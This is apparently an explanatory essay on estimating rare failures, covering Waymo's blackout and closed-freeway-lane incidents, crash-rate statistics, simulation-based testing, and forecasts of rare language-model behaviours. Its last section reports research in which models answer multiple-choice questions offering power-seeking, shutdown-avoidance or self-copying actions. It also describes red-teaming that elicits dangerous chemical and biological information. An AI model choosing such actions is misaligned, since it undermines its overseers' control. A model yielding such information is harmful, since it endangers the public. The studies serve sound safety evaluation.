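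An outage of this size is rare but foreseeable in a state with earthquakes, wildfires and a history of power cuts. Waymo had also received requests for help from its cars during smaller outages, and could have estimated the demand in a larger one just by scaling those requests up to the number of cars and dark signals. In ISO 21448, a scenario is "unknown" if the developer has not identified it, even if the developer could have done so. A large blackout may have been unknown to Waymo in this sense.

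Koopman went further in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), arguing that after a bad response to a blackout, regulators should require "some sort of proof that the earthquake scenario will be handled properly". An earthquake could cut power and phone service together, damage roads, and require far more emergency vehicles. Information about power outages would be of little help to a car that had lost its connection or faced a collapsed road. The update addresses one cause of simultaneous requests to remote operators, but the cars still all depend on those operators.

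Koopman's demand doesn't require a list of disasters, so it could be met even if no company can prove its cars will handle every one. Regulators could borrow the nuclear practice of assuming that a whole safety system has failed. For a robotaxi fleet, they would assume that no operator answers for six hours, and ask where the cars would stop. If every car could reach the kerb without help, it would matter much less why no operator had answered. Koopman has also suggested mock disaster drills at Waymo's test sites, with city officials present. In a paper written two months before the blackout, the law professor Matthew Wansley and a co-author proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

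California rules from April 2026 let local emergency officials declare an area off limits, and automated vehicles already inside must then leave, Sierra Daily News reported. The rules also set new standards for remote operations staff. But an order to leave won't help if the cars have stopped and can't move until an operator answers them.

Waymo continued to expand after the blackout. San Diego's public transport agency protested against the company's plans to operate there, warning that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys. In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission approved the updated passenger safety plan that Waymo needed for the larger area. They ruled the protest out of scope, partly because the DMV is responsible for whether the cars drive safely. They had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and the company described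 its response teams, operational measures and messages to passengers, which is much less than the proof Koopman wanted.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened its freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The following spring, its cars began driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes one such event in Phoenix on 11 April and five more on 19 April. The cars drove past ramp closure signs. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, made changes and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane, and Waymo stopped freeway service again.

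The filing gives two reasons. The cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Both fit ISO 21448 better than a standard for malfunctions. The first is poor performance, and the second looks like a gap in the specification of how the car should rank hazards.

Waymo, which owns its whole fleet, recalled 3,871 cars by updating their software. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

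Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. In early November, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Waymo says the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

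On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that "recurring incursions" put construction workers at risk and had continued despite the corrective action taken after May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, which Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* lists as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It kept its service on ordinary streets and planned to continue freeway tests with a trained specialist in the car.

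Later that month, Waymo issued two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. The first concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had fixed before it filed the notice. The second concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo still had no final fix for this problem and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex road conditions before they can return to freeways in California. The DMV has set no date for a decision.

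### Is a construction closure abnormal?

Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also said the closed-lane recall addressed "unusual circumstances", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

A closure is uncommon on any given mile of freeway, but a fleet that drives freeways every day will encounter closures repeatedly. Closures are also normal in the functional sense, since road authorities close lanes to keep freeways in repair. They need no special explanation either. Waymo described the Phoenix closures in its filing as "pre-planned", so they were scheduled before the cars arrived, whereas a citywide blackout comes without such notice.

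The abnormal part was the cars' behaviour. The fleet had eleven incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, or about one every four days. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. If there were tens of thousands, an incursion was unusual for any one car, but workers in the closed lanes would still face one every few days.

The incidents also show why it is hard to divide scenarios into known and unknown. After April, "freeway construction zone" was a known hazardous scenario, and the June update was supposed to make it safe. But closures differ in their cones, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic, and the update may have fixed the arrangements Waymo had seen but not others. The November closures were a known scenario that Waymo had failed to fix if described broadly, but each was new if described in enough detail. A developer can therefore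 make almost any failure look unforeseen by describing it narrowly, which is a reason to decide before testing begins how broadly to define each scenario.

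## Estimating how often driverless cars crash when serious crashes are rare

In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet with the same death rate would drive about 92 million miles between deaths on average, so measuring that rate on the road would take an enormous amount of driving. To reduce the driving needed, researchers have tried simulations that make dangerous situations far more common than in real traffic, and then corrected the crash rate for the change. The correction is exact in theory, but the resulting estimate includes only the kinds of crash that the simulation can produce.

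### How many miles a safety claim needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This figure is in line with the 3/n rule. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously.

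This test is hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, and would have only a 5% chance of passing with no deaths. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out the mileage for two more demanding claims:

| Claim about the fleet | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
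|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Its rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

Estimating the injury rate takes far fewer miles of driving than estimating the death rate, because injuries are about 70 times as common. The report concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test driving them before release.

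### What 271 million driverless miles establish

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

The published rates imply that driverless cars had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,023. Chance can't explain a gap of that size. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the rates imply three where human drivers would have had 58. A count as small as three is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% range, about nine, is far below 58.

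*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found a similar reduction in injuries. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than people. Crashes serious enough to report to the police were 68% less frequent overall, but only 35% less frequent in San Francisco. The institute could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage.

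Waymo's total is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that distance would establish parity with human drivers on deaths only if there had been none. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes a crash in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, in which a speeding SUV hit cars waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes people killed in crashes that someone else caused. Even if this were the only death in 271 million miles, the 95% upper bound on the fleet's death rate would be about 1.75 per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to show parity.

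The national death rate is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it counts deaths on motorcycles, rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets in five urban areas with little snow. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman adds that new cars are much safer than the average car on US roads, which is about 12 years old, so a comparison with new cars would be stricter.

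Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. The low number of serious crashes suggests that deaths are lower too, as long as the ratio of deaths to serious injuries is similar for driverless cars and human drivers. A rare fault that mostly causes fatal crashes would make that assumption false. The 271 million miles also include several years of software and hardware versions, so there is much less evidence about the newest one.

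The frequency of citywide failures should be measured per year of service in each city rather than per mile. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. By mid-2026, this totaled roughly 15 city-years of service. If a type of citywide failure had never occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on its frequency would still be one every five years in each city. Waymo calculates its error ranges with the Poisson distribution, which treats crashes as independent. That is reasonable for separate collisions, but not for a blackout that affects a thousand cars at once.

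### The curse of rarity

The accuracy of an estimated crash rate depends on how many crashes were observed. With k crashes, the typical error is about 1/√k of the estimate, so 100 crashes give an error of about 10%, regardless of how many miles the cars drove. If engineers halve a car's crash rate, they need twice as many miles to measure the new rate equally well, so each improvement makes the next one harder to detect.

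Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity also makes it hard for a car's software to learn. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters in many small steps, and the direction of each step, called the gradient, is estimated from a batch of data. If one moment of driving in a million is dangerous, almost every batch contains only safe moments. These moments provide very little information about how to avoid a crash, but they still add noise to the gradient estimate.

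Their theorem quantifies how much noise the data that isn't safety-critical adds to the gradient. Suppose a share p of the data is safety-critical and the rest contributes nothing to the gradient on average. Leaving out the rest then keeps the average gradient the same. If the typical size of the gradient is also unrelated to whether a moment is critical, leaving out the rest reduces the variance by a factor of at least 1/p. If p is one in a million, the variance falls at least a millionfold.

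Liu and Feng say the problem grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as −log₁₀ p. The variance grows as 1/p, which is less dramatic but still severe. They point out that the assumptions do not have to hold exactly. A more practical difficulty is deciding which moments are critical, since danger can come from countless combinations of weather, road layout and other road users' behaviour.

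### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the frequency of a rare event by drawing samples from a distribution in which the event is common, then weighting each sample to undo the change. If a situation x has probability P(x) in real traffic and probability q(x) in the simulator, its weight is

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

A crash in a situation that the simulator makes 1,000 times as common therefore counts as one thousandth of a crash. After n simulated trips, the estimated crash rate per trip is

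(1/n) × (the sum of w(x) over all trips that end in a crash)

This gives the right answer on average. The simulator produces situation x about n × q(x) times, and multiplying by the weight turns this into n × P(x), which is how often the situation would appear in n trips through real traffic.

Suppose that another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and that the car under test crashes in one in ten of those cases. Cut-ins would then cause a crash on one trip in a million, so a simulator that copied real traffic would need to run about 100 million trips to produce 100 such crashes.

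Now suppose that the simulator includes a sharp cut-in on half of all trips. The weight of such a trip is 0.00001 / 0.5, or 0.00002. In 2,000 trips, there will be about 1,000 sharp cut-ins and 100 crashes, so the estimate is

100 × 0.00002 / 2,000 = 0.000001

That is again one in a million, from 2,000 trips instead of 100 million.

The estimate depends on an accurate figure for how often drivers cut in on real roads. If they actually do so on three trips in 100,000 rather than one, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. Running more simulated trips would not reveal the error, because every weight is calculated from the same wrong figure.

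### When the simulator misses a kind of crash

Suppose that the car in the example has a second weakness. On one trip in 50,000, it meets a ladder that has fallen off a van, and one time in ten it crashes into it. This adds two crashes per million trips, so the true crash rate is three in a million. The result of a 2,000-trip simulation depends on how often the simulator includes ladders:

| Share of simulated trips with a ladder | Estimated crashes per million trips |
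|---|---|
| None | About 1 |
| 1 in 50,000, as in real traffic | About 1 in most runs, but about 500 in one run out of 250 |
| 1 in 4 | About 3 |

If the simulation includes no ladders, the estimate is wrong however long it runs, and a longer run only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Importance sampling requires q(x) to be above zero for every situation x that can occur in real traffic and lead to a crash.

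The middle row satisfies this condition, and its average over many runs is the correct three in a million. But an engineer usually sees only one run, and a single run is almost always misleading. In 249 runs out of 250, no car hits a ladder and the estimate is too low by a factor of three. In the remaining run, one ladder crash with a weight of 1 accounts for nearly all of the estimate.

A traffic simulator that varies only the behaviour of other drivers assigns zero probability to failures of the car itself, even though real cars have them. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reports that a front wheel came off a Waymo in Austin on 31 May 2025, and the passenger suffered a minor injury.

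### Accelerated testing with dense reinforcement learning

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) uses importance sampling with traffic that a neural network partly controls. Most of the time, the vehicles around the test car behave like those in recorded human driving. At selected moments, the network sets the probability that one nearby vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. The importance weight of a whole test is the product of the weights at every time step.

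The network learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving higher rewards when the resulting traffic makes the crash estimate more precise. To deal with the curse of rarity, the researchers removed uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why they call the method "dense". In a simpler experiment, where the only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

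In the basic test, a simulated car drove 400 metres along a two-lane highway. Out of every 10 million tests, it crashed in 1.58 in natural traffic and 32,100 in the altered traffic. An average crash in the altered traffic therefore counted as about 1/20,000 of a crash in natural traffic. Reaching the chosen precision took 190 million tests in natural traffic and about 91,000 in the altered traffic, or about 2,100 times fewer.

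The speed-up was smaller than 20,000 because the weights varied. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough. Nearly ten times as many were needed because a few crashes with large weights can largely determine the estimate.

Feng and colleagues checked the result by running 234 million tests in natural traffic, and found that the crash rates, crash types and collision speeds matched the weighted results to within the precision of the experiment. They also put a real car, running open-source driving software, on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic. Estimating the crash rate to the chosen precision took about 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million each in natural traffic.

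In one variant of the method, the network trained on data generated by its own current strategy. Crashes became more frequent during training, but the final estimate of the crash rate was too low. A simulator can therefore produce many crashes and still miss important ones. The researchers avoided the problem by collecting the training data with a fixed strategy.

The natural traffic used for comparison was also simulated. The study shows that the fast method agrees with the slow one, but both rely on the same model of how people drive. If real drivers cut in more often than the model assumes, or respond differently to a hesitant driverless car, both methods will give the same wrong crash rate.

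The simulator also varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road. Feng and colleagues say a full test should cover other features, including road rules, temporary changes, weather and digital information. The simulator therefore left out dead traffic lights, closed freeway lanes and lost phone connections. The method could have measured how often Waymo's cars collide with drivers who cut in, but not how the cars would behave in the San Francisco blackout.

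### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing also makes a simulation more dangerous, but its goal is to find failures rather than count them. A search program controls the random parts of the simulation and looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes applying the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. The search found several kinds of near-collision. The researchers reported these to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the case for certifying the system.

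*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. At each time step, the search program chose how the pedestrians accelerated and what errors the car's sensors made. It received a small penalty for each unusual choice and a very large one if the run ended without a collision. The large penalty grew with the distance between car and pedestrian, which guided the search towards collisions. The highest-scoring run was therefore a collision that needed as little unusual behaviour as possible.

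The car's driving model ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road, so the car could react too late to someone moving quickly from the kerb. The search found collisions that depended on this weakness. However, which collision counts as most likely depends on the pedestrian model. This one assumed that pedestrians, on average, walk in a straight line at a constant speed, whatever the car does. Koren and colleagues left a more realistic model to future work.

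*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) formally sets out *adaptive stress testing* as a search for the single most likely path to failure. Engineers can use that path to see what to fix, but not to estimate how often the car will crash, because the crash rate is the sum of the probabilities of all such paths. Suppose that car A can crash in only one way, with a probability of one in a million per trip, and car B can crash in 100,000 ways, each with a probability of one in a billion. Car B's most likely failure is a thousand times less probable than car A's, but car B crashes on one trip in 10,000, a hundred times as often as car A.

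Engineers can use the two methods together. They might find the ladder in the earlier example through a stress test, then add ladders to the importance sampler to find out how much they matter. But the stress test can only reveal problems with ladders if its simulator contains them.

### Can simulation replace road testing?

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a system poses to society. Testing selected scenarios measures the risk in those scenarios. Under ISO 21448, the standard for harm that occurs without a malfunction, a developer also needs evidence about the average risk to society.

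The standard gives the example of automatic emergency braking, where the hazard is a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. Using traffic statistics, the developer divides the total distance driven by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between such collisions for human drivers. The system must go at least that far between false brakings, with a safety factor added. The developer then uses a Poisson model to convert this criterion into a distance for the test fleet to drive.

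For more automated cars, the same calculation gives a test distance too long for any developer to drive. A draft technical specification suggests that level 3 systems, which let the driver stop watching the road, need about as much test driving as current level 2 systems, which require the driver to keep watching. That much driving is feasible, but it can't support as strong a claim about fatal crashes when nobody is watching for mistakes.

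Betschinske and colleagues then assessed the known ways to reduce test driving. Every approach had substantial shortcomings, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The car-parts supplier Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests, funded the study and co-operated on it.

Near misses offer some extra evidence. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, recommends tracking them because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. But a car may not detect its own near misses. In one of his examples, a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car records that it kept the required two metres away and detects no problem. To detect this near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had not moved.

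### Many rare situations add up

In his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman objects to companies that dismiss an incident as a rare "edge case". Each strange situation may be very unlikely, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore. He compares the problem to studying a lottery by looking at a million tickets. The sample would probably not include the grand prize, the result that matters most to the players.

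Many of these situations are new combinations of ordinary things. A driverless car's training data will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a pedestrian is leaning on a fixed stop sign, the car should stop and then drive on when the way is clear, but if a road worker is holding a stop sign on a pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns it round.

The number of situations matters a great deal for a company that fixes each problem after its cars first meet it. Suppose that a car meets some dangerous situation once every 100,000 miles on average, and that all the situations are equally common:

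| Number of different situations | How often each occurs | Share met at least once in 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once per million miles | All |
| 1,000 | Once per 100 million miles | 93% |
| 100,000 | Once per 10 billion miles | 3% |

In the first case, the company could find every problem within a few million miles. In the last case, 97% of the danger would remain even if the company fixed how its cars handled every situation they had met in 271 million miles.

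Liu and Feng say that the shape of the distribution, including whether it has a long tail, is not essential to the problem. This is true for measuring a crash rate, which depends only on the total. For reducing the rate, Koopman's point matters more, because the three fleets in the table start with the same danger but differ greatly in how much of it they can remove.

Waymo can reasonably reply that its cars meet strange situations in ordinary driving, so its injury rate, which is far below the human rate, already includes the harm from them. This is strong evidence that rare situations have not created a large risk of injury on the streets where Waymo has driven most. The evidence is weaker for deaths, because so few serious crashes have occurred, and weaker still for a new city with different roads and weather.

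Koopman doubts that training alone will solve the problem in the foreseeable future, and considers remote human assistants essential. Remote assistance requires a car to recognise that it needs help, but machine-learned models tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant then needs enough time to understand the scene, which may take tens of seconds, and a way to resolve the situation.

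## Forecasting a language model's rarest responses from a small test

Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries before release, but users may then send it billions a day, so a model that passes every test query may still fail many times in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, measured how close each test query came to causing a failure. They then used the queries that came closest to forecast the worst case among far more queries.

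### Elicitation probability

A model may answer the same query differently each time. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that one sampled response to it shows a specified behaviour. If 3 out of 10,000 responses to a query explain how to make a poison, its elicitation probability is about 0.03%. A test that samples one response per query will almost certainly pass both this query and one with an elicitation probability of one in a billion, although the first is 300,000 times as likely to produce the instructions.

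Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. The last column works them out for four queries with elicitation probabilities of 60%, 10%, 1% and zero:

| Quantity | Definition | Four queries |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | The highest elicitation probability among n queries | 60% |
| Behaviour frequency | The share of queries with an elicitation probability above a threshold, here 50% | 25% |
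| Aggregate risk | The probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, with one response to each | 64% |

The aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even if no single query is dangerous.

### Extending a line through the highest scores

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Averages of many independent measurements tend towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how the measurements are distributed. Similarly, maxima tend towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) describes the tail of each type. A Gumbel tail thins out exponentially, a Fréchet tail thins out more slowly, and a Weibull tail stops at an upper limit.

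Jones and colleagues assume a Gumbel tail. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, so a line extended to higher scores never gives a probability above 1. If the tail is of the Gumbel type, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line at high scores:

log S = aψ + b

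The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test by least squares. From a test of 1,000 queries, they estimate that about one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, about two in 1,000 reach the second highest, and so on. To forecast the worst of a million queries, they find the score at which the line gives S = 1/1,000,000 and convert that score back into a probability.

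They expect a Gumbel tail partly because of an analogy with training. A language model's average error falls as a power of the computing effort used to train it. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of search, so its result might improve in a similar way. The analogy doesn't prove this, and the method depends on whether real scores fall on a line.

### A worked example

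Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% reach one in 10,000. Between these two levels, −log p shrinks from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries:

| Level that one query reaches in every | −log p | Elicitation probability |
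|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 6.5% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 45% |

The first two rows come from the test and the rest are forecasts. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the worst query should produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although the worst query in the test did so only once in 10,000.

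The same line gives the other two quantities. The aggregate risk is about 12% for 100,000 queries and 73% for a million. About one query in 2.4 billion has an elicitation probability above 50%. This last figure is very sensitive to the slope. If −log p shrank by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 at each step beyond the one-in-1,000 level, it would be one query in 49 billion.

### Forecasts of dangerous instructions

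Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned to help without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out one piece of harmful information. The researchers split these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could compare each forecast with the true worst case. They did this for two Claude models and their base models.

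In most of the experiments, the behaviour was one fixed sentence containing the information, because a computer can calculate the probability of a given sentence directly. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that this is only a handcrafted proxy. A model can give the same information in many other words. Their method estimates the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, using fewer samples than brute force needs.

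For comparison, Jones and colleagues used a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores rather than a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means that the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten:

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail forecast | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
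| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For worst-query risk, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with 250 for the baseline. The forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, versus 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

The forecast errors varied widely around the average. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports only a more favourable figure, 86%, for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

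The new method's accuracy depended heavily on the size of the test. With 100 test queries and a deployment of 10,000, it did no better than the baseline, with an error of 2.15 against 2.10. With 1,000 test queries, its error fell to 1.29, while the baseline's barely changed. The smaller test may have done worse because its ten highest scores are the top tenth, which may be too far from the extreme tail to fall on the same line.

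In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked whether each response contained a key term, rather than using a fixed sentence. The worst-query forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the worst elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method forecast a value above 50% three times out of four. This figure does not count false alarms, so a method that always forecast high values would also do well on it.

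### Power-seeking answers and automated red-teaming

The second set of experiments involved no attackers. Companies often give a model a system prompt, a standing instruction that sets its role, and unlucky wording might make the model more inclined to misbehave. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for roles in areas such as sales and medicine and combined them with 107 multiple-choice questions, each of which offered one misaligned action. In 41 of the questions, that action would increase the model's power. In the others, it would help the model avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere.

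On single questions, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The advantage was smaller on the questions that matter most, where no system prompt in the test had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, with errors of 14 and 18 points. The two methods did about equally well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time. The researchers caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do in an open-ended task.

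The third application was automated red-teaming, in which one model writes attacks on another to find its weaknesses. With a fixed budget, a developer can buy many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. In 223 settings, Jones and colleagues forecast which choice would find the more dangerous query, and they were right in 63%. Always picking the option that won more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right in 79% of cases. Anthropic reports only the 79% figure in its summary, and describes those settings as the ones where the choice is important.

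### Why the forecasts tend to be too high

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) traced part of the forecasting error to the method itself. On average, the highest score in a small test lies further out in the tail than the method assumes, which tilts the line towards higher risk. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, using 1,000 queries to forecast the worst response in 100,000 will on average give the level expected for the worst in about 460,000.

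This bias would explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk only a third of the time. It also grows with the distance of the forecast, which fits their observation that longer forecasts in the red-teaming experiment overestimated more. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* describes over-prediction as the safer direction, but developers can't rely on the bias as a safety margin because other errors can outweigh it.

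One of these errors occurs when the tail curves. If the true tail is heavier than exponential, the highest scores rise faster than the line and the forecast is too low. If it is lighter, the forecast is too high. Zhou found that checking the tail's shape first takes far more data than the forecast itself. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a small model's inputs seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier, and a standard test of fit showed no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only about a thirtieth as large.

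Zhou's larger experiment gives the Gumbel assumption some support. After a suitable transformation, the toxicity tails of four models were close to the Gumbel type, though two were slightly lighter. But these tails came from toxicity scores for single responses, and elicitation probabilities might have a different tail.

### A second, rarer kind of query

A more serious error occurs if the test happens to miss the most dangerous kind of query. Suppose the worked example describes almost all queries, but one in 10,000 is in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. These queries have an elicitation probability of 20%. The developer draws the test queries at random from the same pool as the deployment queries, so there is no distribution shift.

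If a share ε of the pool is of the rare kind, the probability that m test queries include none while n deployment queries include at least one is

(1 − ε)^m × (1 − (1 − ε)^n)

With 1,000 test queries and 100,000 in deployment, this is about 90%. In that case, the test gives the same ten highest scores as before, and the same forecast:

| In 100,000 queries | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7% | About 20% |
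| Aggregate risk | 12% | 88% |

The other 10% of tests include at least one rare query. If a test includes exactly one, and the other nine of its ten highest scores stay on the original line, the least-squares fit gives a worst-query risk of about 98%. The forecast is therefore either far too low or far too high, depending on whether the test happens to include a rare query. A test of 30,000 queries would include at least one 95% of the time. But the line would describe the rare kind only if all ten of the highest scores came from it, and that would take a test of about 100,000 queries, as many as the deployment.

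Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and extending the pattern downwards. The comparison also illustrates the method's weakness, because many lakes have a thermocline, a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above it don't reveal it.

To look for underestimates on real prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and calculated the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for all eleven models they tried. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true worst case was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

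This was a hard test for the method because each forecast used only 44 prompts, fewer than half as many as the smallest test in the original study, and the first word of a reply is a weak indicator of how harmful the reply is. Schwarzer and Niekum also used 5,000 prompts to forecast five other scores, including the length and toxicity of replies, for 50,000 prompts. On average, the forecasts were too high for four of the five scores. One of those four was a similar offensive-word score, for which the forecasts had been too low with 1,000 test prompts. The direction of the error can therefore change with the behaviour and the size of the test.

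They propose changing the model rather than the forecasting method. During extra training, they repeatedly split a set of queries into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjusted the model to make the line's forecast more accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt made the models answer ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version left the model working normally and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2.

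The password training included the same kinds of rare attack as the final test, so it can help with rare kinds of query that developers have already collected. There is no evidence that it helps with kinds they have never seen.

### Do the test queries resemble those in use?

Jones and colleagues assumed that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and varied only the number of queries. Their simulated attackers all followed the same instructions, which real attackers would not do. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, suggest that the straight line may be due more to how harmfulness varies among the prompts in a dataset than to how a model's responses vary in a given situation. If so, a forecast applies to a particular model on a particular pool of queries, and forecasting for a different pool would require a new test.

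Small changes in a query's wording can greatly change its elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had an elicitation probability of about one in eight million, but one rewording raised it to 28%. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded queries to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the remaining 70%. However, they split the queries at random, so both parts would usually have contained rewordings of the same question, and the second part was only about 2.3 times as large as the first.

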